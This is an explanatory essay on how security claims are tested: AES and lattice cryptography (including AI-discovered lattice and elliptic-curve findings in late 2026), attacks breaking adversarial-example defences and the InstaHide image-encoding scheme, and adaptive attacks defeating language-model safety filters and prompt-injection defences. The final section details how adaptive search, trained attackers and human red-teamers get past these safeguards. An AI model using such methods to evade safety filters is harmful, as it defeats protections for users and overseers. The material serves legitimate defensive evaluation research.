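AES has an exact security goal. Without the key, nobody with a feasible amount of computing should be able to tell the cipher apart from a random rearrangement of all possible 16-byte blocks. The three-round version fails this goal because the zeros let an attacker tell it apart without recovering any of the key. Image-cipher designers rarely stated such a goal, so it was often unclear what would count as a break.

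Cryptographers have also proved that if AES meets its goal, cipher block chaining with a fresh random starting block meets the chosen-plaintext standard, provided nobody encrypts an enormous amount of data under one key. Anyone who could tell two encrypted photographs apart could therefore also tell AES from a random rearrangement. Cryptographers can then concentrate on AES instead of examining every program that uses it.

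Nobody has proved that AES is secure. A general proof that some cipher resists every feasible attack as its keys grow longer would settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Confidence in AES comes from its spare rounds and from more than 25 years of failed attacks by capable people who knew the whole design.

Post-quantum standards work in much the same way, except that the underlying problem is easier to state. In the problem called learning with errors, the attacker sees many equations of the form

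$$a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_n s_n + e = b \bmod q$$

and has to find the secret numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The attacker knows the $a$'s and $b$, but each equation contains a different small random error $e$. Without the errors, school algebra would solve the equations. With them, the usual method of adding and subtracting equations makes the errors pile up until they drown out the answer. Finding the secret amounts to finding the nearest point of a lattice. The standard ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, has a proof that breaking it would require solving a version of this problem. The proof is only as good as the problem, and someone may find a faster way to solve it.

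Failed attacks are hard to count because researchers seldom publish them. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, urges AI companies to help by reporting which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A count of attempts would make a cipher's survival much more informative about its security.

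### The lattice results of November 2026

The panel was responding to four papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, two weeks after sharing the results with several panel members. The main result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, in which the numbers $a_i$ follow a repeating pattern that keeps keys short. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the corresponding signature standard, both use structured lattices.

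These standards build keys from $k$ components of $n$ numbers each. For a fixed $k$, the new algorithm takes about

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps, where $O(\log n)$ means at most some fixed multiple of $\log n$. If that multiple were 1 and the logarithm to base 2, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. A cost of $2^n$ would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Making $n$ larger therefore buys much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

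CIRG estimates that, even against the smallest versions of the two standards and under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need far less computation and are still far from practical. The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing $k$ and keeping $n$ at 256, so they do not scale in the way that helps the new attack most.

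In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concludes that the results do not break the standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break.

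Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this and other findings in the papers meaningful support for unstructured systems. It recommends that organisations continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level that is practical for them and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also wants systems that let people replace a broken cipher quickly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

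### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The more serious news that week came on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

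On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are unaffected.

The National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance on 2 December. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use to agree on keys and prove their identity, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Nobody has officially confirmed this. The recommended remedy replaces public-key methods, which suggests that AES is not affected.

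If Valsorda is right, nobody publicly reported the weakness during about 40 years of work on elliptic-curve cryptography. Long survival therefore doesn't guarantee that a vetted cipher is secure. It is still far better evidence of security than the image ciphers had, since finding this flaw apparently took frontier AI models.

The secrecy departs from the openness that makes this kind of testing credible. Publishing the attack could help criminals or foreign governments before organisations have replaced the affected systems. But without details, outside experts can't check the claims, and organisations can't tell which systems to fix first. Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to speak, and notes that NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice research. According to a Reuters report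 that Soghoian cites, the NSA had already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography on 6 December and proposed rules for any future work, including one that would let it see findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI had defended such research the day before, arguing that adversaries could make the same discoveries.

### Replacements and review

When the news came, three post-quantum standards were already available to switch to. NIST had published them in August 2024, after a process that began in 2016, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's plan for the change. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to the British agency's chief technology officer. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore bring forward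 their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

NIST had prepared the standards for the arrival of quantum computers, so it was partly luck that they also avoided the new weaknesses. The preparations were incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong to the same mathematical family, structured lattices, and that the key-exchange backup from outside this family is unfinished. A large advance against that family could therefore affect both main replacements at once.

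The review process involved NIST and a community of experienced attackers, both in place for decades, as well as CIRG, which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG could assess the lattice papers by the day of their release because Anthropic had shared the results in advance.

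In July, after the HAWK result, Green argued that the timing was good, because a powerful new way of attacking ciphers is most useful while the world is still choosing their replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green thinks the best outcome would be confidence in the problems that survive. But switching ciphers cannot protect messages already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later.

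## 2013 to 2021: machine-learning defences that fell to attacks designed for them

In 2013, researchers reported that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Over the following years, other researchers proposed hundreds of defences, tested them and published good scores. A small group of attackers then broke many of them. Image ciphers have a similar history, but one important difference is that researchers usually tested these defences with attacks rather than with the statistics they used for ciphers.

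### Adversarial examples

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck", and picks the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier choose the wrong label. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture that a classifier correctly labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the classifier labels the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

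Most defences set a limit $\epsilon$ on how far the attacker may change any pixel value. Starting from a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a picture $x'$ such that

$$|x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j, \qquad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier. For small colour pictures, a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest.

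Attackers find such pictures with the method that developers use to train the network. Training calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ brings back any value that has passed the limit. An attack may repeat this hundreds of times.

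Small changes are enough because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 values by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing each value by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.17, because the changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker chooses the direction of every change, the total moves by 9.6.

Designers typically tested a defence by choosing a set of pictures and a limit on how much an attack could change each one, running some attacks, and reporting the share of pictures that the network still classified correctly. Two popular test sets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Many designers claimed that their defence would hold even if the attacker knew the whole design and all the network's parameters. This assumption is stricter than Kerckhoffs's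 principle, which lets the defender keep a key secret.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Early attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. All ten failed against an attacker who knew about the detector, and six were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who didn't.

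In one of these methods, Grosse and others gave the network an extra label, "adversarial", and trained it on pictures they had already attacked. The retrained network caught 98.5% of the pictures that Carlini and Wagner made by attacking the original network for handwritten digits. When they attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time with only slightly larger changes, at an average distance from the original picture of 2.26 instead of 2.05.

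Gong and others used a separate network as the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function with eleven outputs, ten for the digits and one for "adversarial". The eleventh output was the largest whenever the detector would reject the picture. An ordinary attack on this function fooled both networks at once, again with 100% success.

The detectors had learned to recognise the output of particular attacks. An attacker who knew which features a detector relied on could produce adversarial examples without them. Five of the ten methods made the attacker's task no harder, and three made it only slightly harder. The other two helped only on simple images such as digits.

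Using several detectors together did not solve the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports effective attacks on combinations of defences and concludes that they were not significantly more resistant than their individual parts.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is useless, even when the network is easy to fool. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Rounding an undefended classifier's scores very finely, say to the nearest millionth, leaves its decisions practically unchanged, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. But almost everywhere, a small enough change to the picture now leaves the scores exactly as they were, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow.

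This is called gradient masking. The test procedure fails against the defence, but an attacker can still break it by making slightly larger changes to the picture and measuring how the scores respond.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked for masked gradients in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed security against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the designers had set.

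One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the encoding is also a staircase. The designers had written an attack for their own defence and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under it. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack that ran the network as normal but calculated the gradient as if the staircase were a smooth ramp.

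Other designers relied on randomness. Xie and others resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. They wrote that an attack accounting for many of these random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues built such an attack by averaging the gradient over random choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

Careful readers could sometimes have spotted the masking in the designers' own results. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less. Yet a stronger version of thermometer encoding, trained on adversarial examples, kept 80% accuracy against its designers' attack with full knowledge of it, but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different network. Another warning sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes, since the attacker could then replace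 a picture of a cat with one of a truck.

A cipher tuned to its statistical tests gives false confidence in much the same way as a defence that masks its gradients, because both score well on tests that can't detect their weaknesses. But the gradient attack was already designed to fool the classifier, so testers could repair it by averaging over the defence's randomness or by smoothing its step functions. No such repair would turn a histogram into an attack on a cipher. Many designers also masked gradients by accident, for example through rounding errors in their code.

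Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the remaining two defences. Both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the resulting pictures correctly. The better of the two, by Madry and others, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried to break them

Designers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reduced the performance of every one. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. Because the thirteen were hand-picked, the result does not show what share of all defences would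 fail.

One defence, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture changes which values are kept, and the network's scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues call this "chaotic partitioning", and the designers of chaotic ciphers similarly treated sensitivity to small changes as a source of security. The attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without the defence would have worked better.

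Some designers stopped testing their defences too early. Pang and others trained several networks to disagree with one another, so that one change to an input would be less likely to fool them all. They reported 48.4% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% by also increasing the number of steps to 250. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to zero.

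Roth and others built a detector that added noise to a picture and checked whether the network's scores stayed stable, on the theory that adversarial examples are fragile. They reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. An attack designed for this detector altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture with another label, both with and without added noise. The classifier mislabelled every altered picture, and the detector caught none of them. Another team independently published a very similar attack.

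The table gives some of the results from both studies. The test pictures and limits differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy reported by designers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
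| Input transformations | Compresses pictures or rebuilds them from pieces | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves pictures towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no questions | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends each picture with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | Checks the label with a separate detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

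The mixup result is close to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without the defence. Partial failures like this also matter, because they show that a component adds little protection even if the whole system still provides some.

Many of the designers' adaptive attacks failed because the designers had reused, unchanged, an attack that broke an earlier defence. Others combined too many goals to pursue at once. In every case, the attacks that worked were simpler. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no fixed attack is enough, since someone can always build a weak defence that stops it. They cite AutoAttack, a strong automatic tool that others had run on four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

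Designers are also poorly placed to judge their own attacks, because they can take a failed attack as good news and stop. An outsider trying to break the defence has a reason to find out why an attack failed. This may be the main advantage of outside testing, since the designers already had the technical tools.

Image classifiers still have no complete defence. In the talk with the guacamole picture, about four years after AutoAttack appeared, Carlini said that progress on CIFAR-10 had levelled off despite roughly 9,000 papers on the subject. He also cut a newly published defence's accuracy from 92% to 5% by changing one character in the attack code.

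### "Crypto pre-Shannon"

Some of these researchers compared their field directly with cryptography. Evans (2018) presented a table of attack success rates in three areas of security in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*. Carlini (2019) credited Evans with the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and added the success rate at which each field would call a defence broken. The last column is from Evans.

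| Field | Attack success rate | Broken if it reaches | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ | Required |
| System security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ | Common |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ | "making progress?" |

On this account, a cryptographer would reject a cipher if an attack doubled the attacker's chance of success from one in $3 \times 10^{38}$, while machine-learning researchers accept a defence that fails half the time and call it broken only when it always fails. The figures are illustrative and don't all measure the same thing. The rate of $2^{-128}$ is the chance of guessing a key in one try, while the machine-learning rate is the share of pictures on which an attack succeeds. Still, the bottom row fits the evidence. Adversarial training, one of the best defences of its time, had 47% accuracy under attack, so the attacker succeeded on about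 half the pictures.

In his slides, Carlini asks whether machine learning is where cryptography was in the 1990s and answers "Maybe not", for two reasons. The first is the success rates. For the second, he shows altered pictures that are all the same mathematical distance from an original, then writes "Claim: We are crypto pre-Shannon". Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical theory of secrecy in the 1940s. Carlini seems to mean that machine learning lacked even an agreed definition of its goal, because a limit on pixel changes is a poor measure of whether two pictures look alike to a person.

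Evans made similar objections to the usual definition. It limits attackers unnaturally, since real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and it treats every adversarial example as equally valuable. Evans also argued that designers should start from the adversary's goals and abilities instead of trying to stop particular attacks. Evans had helped design feature squeezing, a defence that compares a network's answers on a picture and on simplified copies of it. In tests, it detected 98.2% of adversarial digits, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* reports breaking it.

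In 2022, Carlini was still contrasting the two fields in the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Cryptographers, Carlini wrote, got to the point where "AES is basically perfect" in less than six years, while machine-learning researchers kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair, because cryptographers had studied DES for two decades before the AES contest began. Carlini also acknowledged real progress in how researchers test defences and in certified robustness, which mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the network's answer.

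### InstaHide: an image cipher for training networks

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) belongs to both histories because machine-learning researchers proposed it as an ad hoc encryption scheme for pictures. It was meant to let hospitals, for example, train a network on their patients' scans without revealing them, by encoding the scans and training directly on the encodings. Accuracy fell only slightly and training took little extra time, whereas established methods with proofs of privacy are slow or make the network less accurate.

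In the version designed for use with public pictures, InstaHide works as follows:

1. Take two private pictures and $k-2$ pictures from a large public collection, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Choose random weights that add up to 1, and blend the pictures in those proportions.
3. Reverse the sign of each value in the blend with probability one half.
4. Blend the labels of the private pictures with the same weights.

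As a formula, the encoding is

$$e = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2}),$$

where the $x$'s are private pictures, the $p$'s are public ones, the $\lambda$'s are the weights, and $\sigma$ multiplies each value by 1 or −1. Take a single pixel with private values 0.8 and −0.4, public values 0.5 and −0.6, and weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The blend is 0.24, and the published value is either 0.24 or −0.24.

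InstaHide uses new signs and new companion pictures for each encoding, which the designers called a "random one-time private key". This avoided the reused masks that had broken many chaotic ciphers. A related paper on text, *TextHide* (2020), described its security as "cryptographic". The designers conjectured that the work needed to break InstaHide would grow like the number of public pictures raised to the power $k-2$. With a million public pictures and $k = 6$, that would be around $10^{24}$ steps.

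InstaHide's designers did not define exactly what an attacker should be unable to learn. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, pointed out that they called the encodings of different pictures "indistinguishable" because their histograms overlapped and a statistical test detected no difference. Carlini compared this with judging a cipher by checking that its output contains about as many ones as zeros. Designers of chaotic ciphers had judged their work in a very similar way for two decades.

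### How the private pictures came back

The designers published a challenge for attackers, consisting of 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures, with $k = 6$. Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered all 100 pictures in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020).

The attack began by dropping the minus signs, so 0.24 and −0.24 both became 0.24. Random sign changes hide only whether a value was positive or negative, so the step that made the encodings look like noise gave no more protection than publishing the absolute values. People can often still recognise the picture from those values.

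Next, the attackers worked out which encodings shared a private picture. They trained a neural network to compare two encodings, using other pictures they had encoded themselves, and it was right 91% of the time. They grouped the encodings using its answers, and a second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group, raised the accuracy to 96%. Individual mistakes did little harm because each private picture appeared in about 100 encodings.

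The attackers could then set up equations for the hidden pixels, with 5,000 equations and 100 unknown private values at each pixel position. They worked out the weights from the blended labels, or assumed equal weights when both private pictures had the same label. The public pictures were also unknown, but they differed from one encoding to the next, so the attackers could treat them as noise that mostly averages out. A computer search found the private values that fit the equations with the least noise. The recovered pictures were nearly identical to the originals.

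The full attack took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, which Carlini estimated would cost less than $20 to rent. Blending more pictures, which the designers had recommended for greater security, makes the attack work better because an average of many public pictures behaves more like simple noise. Carlini and colleagues found that even $k$ above 100 would not help.

The designers also claimed that releasing fewer encodings of each picture would be safer. Carlini and colleagues developed another attack that works when only one encoding of each picture is available. In a test with $k = 4$, they identified all three public pictures in 69% of the encodings and could subtract them to reveal the private one. This attack needs the full public collection, which held only 9,900 pictures in this test, so it is weaker evidence than the solved challenge.

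A programming mistake allowed a further break. The software picked its random signs with an ordinary random number generator that had only $2^{32}$ possible starting values. The attackers tried them all in 120 hours of processor time and recovered the signs and the weights. Using random signs made InstaHide look more like encryption, but it was less secure than publishing absolute values, which would have erased the signs permanently.

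Sanjeev Arora, the senior designer, responded that InstaHide was never meant to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Limited protection can be useful when the alternatives are too slow, but Carlini objected that the designers had mentioned this limit only after the attack. InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. The designers had told the judges about the attack, which came a month before the award.

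A repair followed, as it had with many image ciphers. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the private pictures before encoding them easily stopped the original attack. They then broke the repaired version with a new attack.

### Learnable encryption and secret transformations

InstaHide belongs to a wider group of schemes, sometimes called learnable image encryption, that scramble pictures but leave enough structure for a network to learn from them. An attacker can use the same structure. If a network can learn to tell encoded cats from encoded dogs, an attacker in the chosen-plaintext game can request encodings of many cats and dogs and train such a network. The attacker then submits one cat and one dog, receives an encoding of one of them, and uses the network to guess which it is, with better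 accuracy than chance.

Carlini and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Their attacker can tell two sets of $n$ training examples apart even if they differ in only one picture and that picture has the same label in both. For any encoding that allows more than 51% accuracy on a non-trivial task, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at least

$$\tfrac12 + \Omega(1/n),$$

where $\Omega(1/n)$ means at least some fixed fraction of $1/n$. With 10,000 examples this advantage may be tiny, and it doesn't recover anyone's picture. But it shrinks too slowly to count as negligible, so no useful encoding of this kind can meet the standard for encryption. Stronger attacks are possible if the encodings support many different tasks, because the attacker can train a network for each and use the combined answers almost like a fingerprint.

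Schemes that use one secret key for every picture can also be broken with a few chosen images, as the toy cipher was, if the key only determines where pixels move and which fixed mask to add. Carlini and colleagues expected similar attacks to defeat other proposals for private training and private image classification, but they did not demonstrate this.

Designers can also use a secret transformation to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The defender alters each picture unpredictably, so the attacker doesn't know exactly what the network will receive. Guo and others relied on this when they rebuilt pictures from randomly chosen pieces, and called the attacker's lack of access to the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without knowing those choices, by finding changes to the pictures that worked on average across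 many possible choices.

This attack assumed that the attackers knew how the defence made its choices. The designers told them that the defence might be stronger against an attacker with incomplete information about that process. A fixed secret key would withhold some of this information, but it protects the classifier only if adversarial examples made without the key fail to fool it. Carlini and Wagner had already tested a similar assumption on the ten detectors by attacking a substitute they had trained themselves on different pictures. The resulting adversarial examples often fooled the real detector as well, although Carlini and Wagner had never seen its parameters.

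## 2022 to 2026: language-model safeguards judged on fixed sets of prompts

The first defences for language models appeared around the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, when developers noticed that an extra instruction could sometimes stop a model from revealing information. Nasr and colleagues write that, within a few years, researchers commonly tested such defences with either a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack given little computing power. They call this strictly worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

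One reason for using fixed prompts is that language models are harder to attack automatically than image models. A picture can change by tiny amounts, so a program can follow the gradient to an adversarial example with little computation. Text changes at least a word at a time, and one word can have a large, unpredictable effect. A well-known automated attack sends about 256,000 queries to produce one short string. Skilled people do better, but they are expensive and vary in ability. A fixed list of prompts costs little and gives every defence the same test.

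### Building and checking a safety classifier

A developer starts with a written policy on what to block, which might allow questions about how nerve agents affect the body but forbid instructions for making them. People or other models label examples as harmful or harmless under this policy, and the developer trains a classifier to predict the labels. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested use small models from the BERT family, which began with a model Google released in 2018. The filters' developers trained these models further on ordinary prompts and known attacks.

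The finished classifier gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using examples held out from training. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful examples blocked (catch rate) | Harmless examples blocked (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 990 (99%) | 100 (1%) |
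| 0.9 | 900 (90%) | 10 (0.1%) |

If the service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, the lower threshold blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The higher threshold blocks 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to raise the threshold, even though nine more harmful requests then get through each day.

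The false positive rate is more reliable than the catch rate. Ordinary users aren't trying to set off the filter, so next month's harmless requests will probably look like last month's. Attackers, however, have good reason to write requests unlike the developer's examples. The catch rate shows that the classifier has learned the policy and will stop harmful requests similar to those already collected. That is useful because some people who misuse a model don't try to hide it, but the catch rate doesn't measure how well the filter will work against those who do.

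Developers usually add two more checks. The first is a list of known jailbreaks. Failing it is serious because anyone can copy a published attack, but passing it shows only that those particular attacks no longer work. The second check uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the false positive rate much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with similar but unsafe ones, to expose both excessive caution and unsafe compliance. The lab marks the set as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

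Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, skipped training and asked a general-purpose model to find and remove planted instructions before an AI agent read the text. They tested this on AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, bookings and payments while an outsider tries to redirect it. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, they missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. At least one of the benchmark's four standard attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases without the filter and in none with it.

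Such numbers depend heavily on the examples tested, even without an adaptive attacker. Data Sentinel's designers reported that the detector missed almost no attacks on one benchmark, but Shi and colleagues found that it missed 48.8% of attacks on AgentDojo.

### Five hundred attempts

The filter with the lower threshold stops 99% of harmful attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of getting through, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With 500 attempts, this is

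$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

The attacker is almost certain to get through, and has an even chance of doing so within 69 attempts. The filter would have to stop about 99.998% of attempts to keep the attacker's chance of success over 500 attempts below 1%.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, a prompt that fails the first time will fail all 500 times it is sent. Requests also differ in how easily they get past a filter. A filter that always blocks 99 out of 100 harmful requests and never blocks the other one has a catch rate of 99%, but repeating any of the 99 will never get it through.

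A test from December 2026 shows how large this effect can be. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the ranking company Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 models with freely downloadable weights, five times each. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. If every run had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been about 56%. Some of the gap comes from averaging over very different models, but it also appears within a single model. The weakest model complied in 44.2% of runs, and at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests, compared with the 95% or so expected under the same assumptions. It seems to have complied with some requests nearly every time and refused others nearly every time.

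Simple repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. But Arena's test did not include attackers who changed their requests after a refusal. Someone who learns from each failure can have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and the formula then underestimates the danger. The 99.3% is best read as a warning that a 99% catch rate gives little protection against persistent attackers, rather than as a forecast.

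### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured what attackers could do when they adapted. Their twelve defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised against earlier attacks.
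- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a secret word. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and flags any action that it takes both times.

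The researchers used four families of attack: gradient methods, an attacking model trained by trial and error, an automated search that kept improving its most promising attempts, and human attackers. They ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence.

The table gives their AgentDojo results for two underlying models. "Static" is the benchmark's standard attack, and "adaptive" is the automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed without an attack.

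| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
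| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer could therefore have tested a useless defence on that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero. The static test was more informative on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it showed that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly helped, before anyone tried an adaptive attack.

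The other five defences did no better. The trained attacker succeeded against RPO on 98% of harmful requests and against Circuit Breakers on all of them. It also defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested. On AgentDojo, the search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign to 96%, from the 2% its designers had reported.

PIGuard was one exception, lowering the search's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across the four underlying models, though Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Spotlighting also seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expected a bigger budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

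Knowing the design helped the attacker. When MELON protected another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacking model had a full description of it. MELON depends on the attacker not anticipating its second run, so it violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Five hundred human attackers

The human attackers competed online in a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

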